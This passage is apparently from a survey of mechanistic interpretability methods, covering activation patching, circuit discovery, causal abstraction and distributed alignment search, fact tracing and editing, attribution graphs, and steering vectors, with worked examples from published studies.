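The experiment above restores clean activity in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. In noising, they insert corrupted activity into a clean run and check whether the model still answers correctly. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions, even though they look symmetrical.

When a component C receives input from A and B, an AND arrangement means that C gives the right answer only if both inputs are right, while an OR arrangement means that one right input is enough.

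| Arrangement | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No change, because B is still wrong | The answer breaks | Necessary but not sufficient |
| A OR B | The right answer returns | No change, because B is still right | Sufficient but not necessary |

A researcher who only restores activity will miss A and B in the AND arrangement, and one who only corrupts it will miss them in the OR arrangement. Real networks contain both arrangements, since a head that relies on an earlier head behaves like an AND and a head with a backup behaves roughly like an OR.

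A component can be sufficient to restore the answer even if earlier components did some of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its activation already reflects the head's work. Restoring the head alone has no effect. A large restoration effect therefore shows only that the needed information had reached the component by that point.

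### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind these measurements is causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics that separates a cause's direct effect from the indirect effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The aspirin is then a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to language models by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between prompt and output. Others had already forced neurons on and off, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit this study with popularising the approach.

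Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio y of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Write y(man, z_nurse) for the ratio when the prompt contains "man" but the mediator z keeps the value it had for "nurse". The three effects are

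total effect = y(man, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

The total effect in the example is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The researcher measures the indirect effect with an activation patch, running the "nurse" prompt with one activation from the "man" prompt.

Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. In the AND arrangement, changing the whole prompt changes the answer, but changing only A doesn't, and neither does changing everything except A. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, even though the total effect is not. For the attention heads that Vig and colleagues tested, the sum was close to the total.

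In GPT-2 small, the bias effect was concentrated in a small share of the attention heads and neurons. Intervening on 10 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144, and intervening on about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as intervening on all of them. The neurons' individual effects summed to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another.

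Part of that gap may come from using a ratio as the score. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.6, each would have an effect of 0.6 and the sum would be 6, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 110. The logarithm of this ratio is a logit difference, and on that scale the ten contributions add. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under several other measures of bias, but none of those was a logit difference.

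### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. If patching a head changes the answer, the head may be writing to the output directly or feeding another head that does. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing what the head sends to one chosen receiver and blocking its routes through other heads.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique to work out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. To measure the path from a head h to a receiver r, they

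1. stored the activations for the original sentence and for a version with three unrelated names;
2. reran the original sentence with h set to its value from the altered version and all other heads frozen at their original values, and saved the resulting input to r;
3. ran the original sentence once more with only r changed to the saved value, and recomputed everything after it.

Any fall in the logit difference then comes from what h tells r without another head in between.

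Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that write directly to the logits, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on. This gave them 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
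| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are disabled |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by a different route |
| Previous token | 2 | Supply the induction heads with the identity of the preceding token |

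The patches showed which heads affected which others, but it took further experiments to establish what each head did. To test whether name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would output if it attended only to a given name. For name movers, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

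They also separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads send about the repeated name: which name it is, and where it first occurred. They built sentences in which one signal was reversed or random, and patched the heads' outputs from these into ordinary sentences. The logit difference roughly followed

LD ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. With both reversed, the difference was −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Position mattered more than the name itself.

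Wang and colleagues then set three tests for the whole circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when the output of every head outside the circuit is replaced by that head's average output.

Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit fell short by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. This test is easy to pass. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of F(M) even though it left out the negative heads and the backup heads, which the model can fall back on.

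Completeness catches such omissions. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and from the model should leave them performing alike:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small

If the model contains a backup that the circuit lacks, removing the main heads will impair the circuit far more than the model. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal produced a gap between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

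Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to matter in some situation. There must be a set K of other heads such that, once K is gone, removing v as well changes performance:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large

Every head passed, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the original difference.

So the circuit explains much of the behaviour but fails the hardest test of completeness. It also leaves the MLPs unexplained, and disabling every MLP after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. The account did correctly predict that if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding an extra mention of "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%.

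### Attribution patching and automated search

Wang and colleagues did much of this by hand on a small model, but patching every connection in a larger one takes a great many runs. Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, has 80,581 connections between its heads and MLPs. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), exact scores take two runs per connection per example, which comes to about 161,000 runs for a single pair of prompts.

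Attribution patching estimates all these effects from three passes through the network. If L is the score and a is an activation, then for a small change

L(a_clean) − L(a_corrupted) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂L/∂a

with the derivative taken at the corrupted run. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations. One backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, supplies ∂L/∂a for every component at once. The researcher then needs only a multiplication for each component or connection.

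The formula assumes that the score changes linearly between the two runs, so it fails when the score doesn't. Suppose the score is L = max(0, a − 2), and a is 1 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run. The real patch raises L from 0 to 3. At a = 1 the slope is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the method misses the component. At a = 5 the slope is 1, so using it would give an estimate of 4, which is too high. The average slope over the interval is 0.75, which gives the correct answer of 4 × 0.75 = 3.

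This is the idea behind EAP-IG, which averages derivatives at several points between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, object that it gives each point equal weight even if the activation barely moves in one step and jumps in the next. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies each derivative by the distance that the activation actually travelled in that step:

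score = Σ_k (∂L/∂a)_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

A program turns such scores into a circuit by keeping the connections whose scores have the largest absolute values. ACDC, an automated search method from 2023, uses real patches instead. It starts at the output and moves backwards, replacing what one component sends to another with the corrupted value. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

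The slower method, ACDC, can find much better circuits than EAP-IG. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared circuits of equal size on a task that requires continuing a repeated sequence of words. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2–15%. One likely reason is that EAP-IG ranks each connection separately, so the highest-ranked connections may not form a working path. The ACDC runs took about 736 GPU-hours, even though the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

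### Would a second search find the same circuit?

Researchers often refer to "the" circuit for a task. Several recent studies repeated the search for a circuit with small changes and compared the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72.

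Méloux and colleagues found that patching effects vary across prompts even before a circuit is selected. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they estimated the effect from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They also resampled the prompts and repeated the whole circuit search on three models, and the overlap between the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56.

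Changing the search settings could alter the circuit more. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant found a circuit with nine connections, only one of which was among the six in the median circuit. Such differences are less alarming because these tiny circuits were poor to begin with, giving a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. If a search hasn't found a working circuit, there is little reason to expect it to find the same one twice.

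Better circuits vary too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that ACDC finds substantially different circuits if it visits the heads within a layer in a different order.<br>

An OR arrangement would produce this. Corrupting the first of two redundant connections has no effect, so ACDC deletes it. The second then becomes indispensable, so ACDC keeps it. Attribution patching has no visiting order, but according to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), its results are sensitive to which names appear in the prompts, which is equally irrelevant.

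If redundancy is the cause, circuits with different connections may still do the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested this on the repeated-sequence task. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, added a mixed condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Someone who compared only the circuits' structure might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

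The circuits' behaviour didn't support this. Makou and colleagues took the connections found in every condition and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, the added connections helped the other bands 97% as much as the band they came from. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect a real difference, as they did in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. Makou and colleagues did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component, so differences could remain there.

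They also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about finding one circuit per task. They extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped considerably within each group but almost not at all between groups. They argue that a comprehensive circuit may be unattainable because nobody can list every way of phrasing a task. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing had fairly little effect, with an average index of 0.80, but they didn't paraphrase the agreement task, and they averaged scores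 over many prompts before choosing a circuit. Near-zero overlap is harder to attribute to noise than the differences between frequency bands. Even so, establishing that the mechanisms are separate requires running each group's circuit on the other group's sentences.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample prompts at least 100 times and report how much the resulting circuits overlap, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Both suggestions are sensible, but a connection that another can readily replace may appear in only half the runs and still contribute to the model's behavior.

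### Tracing facts and editing them

The best-known use of patching is to locate where a model stores facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL completes factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, rather than writing a second prompt. They then restored clean activations at one place at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing. Restoring MLP outputs in the early-middle layers, at the subject's last token, was especially effective at recovering the correct answer. They proposed that these MLPs retrieve the fact, and developed a method, ROME, that changes a fact by editing the weights of one such MLP.

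Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on 145 pairs of prompts and compared adding noise with swapping in another subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was barely noticeable with swapped subjects, and across different settings it was two to five times lower than with noise. Both versions restored several neighbouring layers together, which on its own makes an effect look more concentrated than restoring layers one at a time and adding up the results.

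Noise may exaggerate the peak by creating off-distribution activations, which are internal states that ordinary text would not produce. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely erased the normal attention pattern of an early head that detects repeated names. But they don't dismiss the noise results as illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper peak.

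In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact work best at the layer where tracing finds the largest effect. They edited facts at different layers and found that the tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits could succeed well away from the traced location. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing effect was related to edit success, but knowing only which layer had been edited still predicted success far better.

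This refutes the assumption that a tracing peak marks the best place to change a fact. A successful edit at the peak is also poor evidence that the fact was stored there, since edits elsewhere succeed as well. The tracing measurements could still be right, because they show which activations can restore an answer after the prompt has been damaged, not which weights can be edited to produce a different answer.

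Because layers add to a shared stream, an edit at one layer can change the model's answer even if the fact is stored in another. Suppose the middle MLPs raise "Paris" over "Rome" by 4. An edit to an earlier layer that raises "Rome" over "Paris" by 6 will change the answer, even if the middle MLPs still raise "Paris" by the same amount. The original association would still be in the weights, but the edit would outweigh it. Hase and colleagues' result is therefore compatible both with facts being stored in the middle layers and with facts being spread across many layers. To find the best layer for an edit, a researcher has to try edits at several layers and compare them.

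## Testing a proposed algorithm inside the network

A circuit lists the components behind an answer and the connections between them, but not what they compute. To investigate that, researchers can write down a simple algorithm that would solve the task and test whether the network follows it. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that in one sense researchers already know every cause of a network's behaviour, because they can list all the weights and activations, but they lack a description that people can understand. Causal abstraction defines when a simple description is also faithful to the network.

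### Matching a change in the algorithm with a change in the network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects it computes (a + b) + c. The proposed algorithm has an intermediate variable S = a + b and outputs S + c. On a base input of (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On a source input of (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If the researcher runs the algorithm on the base input but sets S to 9, its value on the source input, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

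The researcher then makes the matching change in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run. This is an ordinary activation patch, which researchers call an interchange intervention when they use it to test a variable of an algorithm. The network should now output 12 as well. An output of 6 would mean the copied activations had no effect, and 15 would suggest they carried the whole answer.

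One match is weak evidence, and this pair of inputs can't distinguish a + b from the other two sums. If the activations held b + c, the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12, and if they held a + c, it would give 10 + 2 = 12. With a source input of (4, 6, 9), the swap would give 13 if the activations held a + b, 16 if they held b + c, and 15 if they held a + c.

The general definition uses a map τ that translates states of the network N into states of the algorithm A. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

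τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the algorithm. Large networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two outputs match:

IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tried)

If 930 of 1,000 swaps match the algorithm's predictions, the accuracy is 93%. This score needs a baseline, because on a true-or-false task where half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, swapping activations that have no effect would score 50%. Even a perfect score doesn't identify a single algorithm, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several different algorithms can align with the same network.

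A swap is most convincing when it should produce an answer found in neither run. Geiger, in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of a transformer that adds two-digit numbers. In 17 + 25 the units carry a 1, and in 30 + 47 they don't. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should turn 42 into 32. If the model then outputs 32, it very probably has something that works like a carry.

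Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test, in which the swaps should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. If certain activations carry only a + b, a researcher can replace their values on (1, 2, 3) with those from (2, 1, 9), where a + b is also 3, and the network should still output 6. Activations outside the hypothesis can be replaced with values from any input. If performance falls, the hypothesis is missing something the network uses. Redwood Research used the test to refine an account of how a small language model continues repeated patterns, and to study a model that checks whether parentheses balance. The test's weakness is that an overly detailed hypothesis passes too easily. If a hypothesis holds that every detail of every activation matters, the researcher can't replace anything, so performance can't fall.

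### Looking for directions instead of neurons

Early tests assumed that each variable of the algorithm occupies its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong in a network with two hidden neurons that computes logical AND. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and

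h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

where a positive output means true. The network gets all four cases right. A natural hypothesis is that it holds the first input in h₁ and the second in h₂. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping in the source's first input should make the answer true, but copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false.

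The network holds the two inputs separately, though not in separate neurons. Its hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°, so each neuron mixes the two inputs. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20°, swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the output is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which counts as true.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation for networks where nobody knows it in advance. Let R be the rotation, P₁ the operation that keeps only the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable, and P₀ the operation that keeps the rest. The patched activation is

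h̃ = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source)

When the variable occupies a single direction v of length one, this becomes

h̃ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

To train R, the researcher runs the proposed algorithm on many pairs of inputs, with the swap, to get the correct answer y* for each pair. Gradient descent then minimises

Loss(R) = − Σ log p(y* | base input, h := h̃)

The network's weights stay frozen, so only the rotation changes. The researcher still has to choose how many coordinates to assign to the variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number as well.

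Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, (w = x) = (y = z). The correct answer is true for AA and BB and for AB and CD, but false for AB and CC. The proposed algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, the best learned rotation reached 100% accuracy, whereas a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. An algorithm whose intermediate variable stores the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. These results are the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used in training, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy.

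Even a score of 100% leaves some doubt about what a variable stands for. The subspace that seems to hold "w = x" might instead hold w and x separately, with later layers comparing them. To check, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation to find the first object inside the equality subspace. It scored 51%, so the network had apparently kept the relation and discarded the objects. They got the opposite result with BERT, a language model, which they tested on whether one sentence entails another. DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another ("dog" entails "mammal", for example). But the second rotation could pick out the word itself with 97–98% accuracy, so the subspace was closer to a representation of the two words than of the relation between them.

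### The dispute over learned subspaces

DAS adjusts a direction until the swap works, so it might succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but is always 0, so only the third determines the output.

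Patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would if v carried x. But v leaves out the only unit the network uses. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and used it to activate the dormant one.

Transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name-position signal in the indirect-object task, first in an MLP that the known circuit doesn't use and then in the residual stream after the same layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction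 means the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it tends to favour the other name, which is the patch's intended effect.

| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
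| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the preference, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the preference. If that direction normally carried the signal, we would expect replacing the whole activation to have a similar effect, unless something else in the MLP usually cancels it. The residual-stream direction looks much less suspect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit that ROME makes, which could explain why edits to a fact can succeed in layers where tracing finds little sign of it.

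Several inventors of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the examples reveal ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. Their main technical objection is that the test for illusions, which compares a direction with and without its disconnected part, also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which makes the only unit the network uses to compute its output seem to be an illusion.

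This objection depends on leaving the remainder at its short length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one before patching along its direction, which makes the output 5, so the third unit passes. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the toy network has only one output and the part of any starting direction that connects to it points the same way. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones, and that evidence has to come from the GPT-2 results.

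Wu and colleagues have a stronger point here. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets over 90% of them right, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They would expect a real variable to score much higher, and cite about 85% in earlier work on the language model Alpaca. A large percentage reduction in preference can also mean very little. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference for that name has halved but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably supplies half of the shift matters even if it can't flip an answer alone.

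The two groups also disagree about how to test DAS on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this tests a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and that DAS, like any learned model, needs many training examples and separate test examples.

Both sides accept the residual-stream direction and the measurements. They disagree partly about whether an explanation of the network should include a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. It shouldn't if the goal is to explain how the model normally produces its answers, and the comparison with the whole component is an easy way to detect such a pathway.

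### When the map does the work

A rotation can only turn activation space around, but causal abstraction doesn't require such a modest map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

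1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means each activation comes from only one input. A flexible enough map can therefore identify which base and source inputs were combined in a swap, look up what the algorithm would output for them, and return an activation that produces that output. The third assumption guarantees such an activation exists. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

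Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and studied the indirect-object task in Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. These models have random weights and can't do the task, so the map must have supplied what they lacked. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that succeed at the task.

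These maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. Rotations gave more sensible results, with near-perfect scores only in the fully trained model and accuracy that rose roughly in step with the model's own. But a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Geiger and colleagues had found a milder version of the problem in 2023, when DAS could raise its score on an untrained network if the hidden layer was much wider than the input.

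Sutter and colleagues conclude that interchange intervention accuracy is meaningful only given an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers usually assume the encoding is linear, in directions and flat subspaces. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do have such variables. This gives some support for using rotations, but less than it seems, because most researchers have searched with linear maps.

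A control like those used for probes should help here. A researcher can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, test the result on unfamiliar names or objects, and count only the accuracy that the trained network adds over the untrained one.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can also avoid fitting the map to the test by finding the features first and intervening afterwards. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that approximates the MLPs' outputs using a sparse dictionary of features. This training did not depend on the behaviours they later studied.

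For a single prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. If a feature has activation a and its connection to a later feature has weight w, the contribution is

contribution = a · w

Lindsey and colleagues kept the strongest contributions and grouped features with similar meanings, which gave an attribution graph. The calculation holds the attention weights at their original values, so the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. The graph also includes error terms for what the substitute model failed to reproduce. It is therefore a hypothesis about the real model, and they tested it by changing features in that model.

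When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph suggested two steps, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, which might have been enough to produce the answer by itself. When the team suppressed the Texas features, the Austin features weakened. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

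This is much like an interchange intervention on a two-step algorithm, state = state_of(city) and answer = capital_of(state). The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a model that relied on the direct route should have kept answering "Austin". However, strong California features might favour "Sacramento" whatever the prompt asks. Inserting the same features into a question about a state's largest city would test this, since the model should then answer "Los Angeles".

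The second case concerned poetry. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model had possible rhymes available before it began the second line, rather than looking for one only at the end. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. The team also inserted features for other words, and in a sample of 25 poems the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

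The most important result is that the words in the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. This is good evidence that the planned word influenced them, because they could have stayed the same if the model had only stored a rhyme for later use.

One advantage of these tests is that nobody trained the features to make the swaps succeed. But the researchers grouped the features by hand and chose how strongly to change them, sometimes pushing activations beyond their normal range. They also report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two cases show that a production model can use an intermediate step and plan a rhyme, but they are weak evidence of how often it does either.

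### Changing a number inside an expression

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, also fitted their description before intervening, and they tested it on many more examples. They proposed that networks represent a structure as a set of fillers, such as words or numbers, each bound to a role, such as "subject" or "numerator". If fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ the vector for its role, the whole structure becomes

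h ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Binding matters because adding the word vectors would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation. McCoy and colleagues learned the vectors, along with W and b, by matching the formula's output as closely as possible to the network's activations.

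Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can edit one part of the structure by subtraction and addition. GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, should answer −14 to −2 + 3 × −4. To change the 3 to an 8, the edit is

h̃ = h − W(f₃ ⊗ r) + W(f₈ ⊗ r)

where r is the role that the number plays in the expression. The prompt still contains a 3, but the answer should become −2 + 8 × −4 = −34. Edits of this type produced the predicted answer 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the average was 90.3%.

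The high score for changing numbers shows mainly that McCoy and colleagues had found how the model encodes them. They edited every layer and every token position where their formula implied that the activations carried information about the 3. Edits to fillers generally worked almost as well when the team edited only the activations at the changed token. Making that token's activations represent an 8 at every layer is close to typing an 8 in the prompt.

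Edits to roles are more revealing. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the team edited the model's activations to move "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way worked 98% of the time. Role edits worked much less well when the team changed only the moved token's activations, so information about structure seems to be spread over several positions. The formula could also represent combinations that weren't used to fit it, such as a familiar word in a new position, which a list of memorised pairs couldn't do.

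None of this shows the order in which the model does the arithmetic. An algorithm that multiplies first computes the intermediate value P = 3 × −4 = −12. To test for it, a researcher would leave every representation of the 3 unchanged, replace only the activations thought to hold P with the activations for P = −32, and check whether the answer still becomes −34.

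## Adding signals: steering and concept injection

McCoy and colleagues changed a 3 into an 8 by subtracting one vector from a model's activations and adding another. Steering is a looser version of this edit, in which the researcher takes a direction that seems to correspond to a concept or behaviour and adds it to the residual stream while the model generates text. It doesn't require a proposed structure for the model's representations.

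### Where steering vectors come from

The usual recipe needs two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as polite and rude replies to the same messages. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/m) Σ h(xⱼ⁻)

Here the x⁺ are the n polite examples and the x⁻ the m rude ones. In a later run, the researcher adds the vector at the same layer, often at every token position:

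h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards politeness and a negative α towards rudeness. Averaging cancels random variation between examples but keeps every systematic difference. Suppose the activations had only two coordinates, one for politeness and one for length, and the averages were (5, 3) for the polite replies and (1, 1) for the rude ones. Then v would be (4, 2), and adding it would make replies longer as well as more polite.

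In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this recipe for character traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. Another language model reads a description of the trait and writes instructions that encourage it, instructions that discourage it, and questions to ask. The subject model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the difference between its mean activations under the two is called a persona vector. Adding the vector brought out the trait in answers to new questions. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning made the model pick up less of that trait from bad training data, presumably because its weights no longer had to change to produce the trait.

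A sparse autoencoder provides ready-made steering vectors, because each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ. A researcher can steer with that feature by adding αdᵢ. Anthropic did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude mentioned the bridge in answers about unrelated topics. But someone has to label the features first, and the labels are often wrong.

MLP neurons can also supply steering vectors, because each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used these fixed vectors to steer open-weight models. They chose neurons without labelled examples, by looking at the passages that most activated each neuron and at what it contributes to the output. The vectors steered about as well as trained ones. This is surprising if single neurons mix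 unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap argue that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once.

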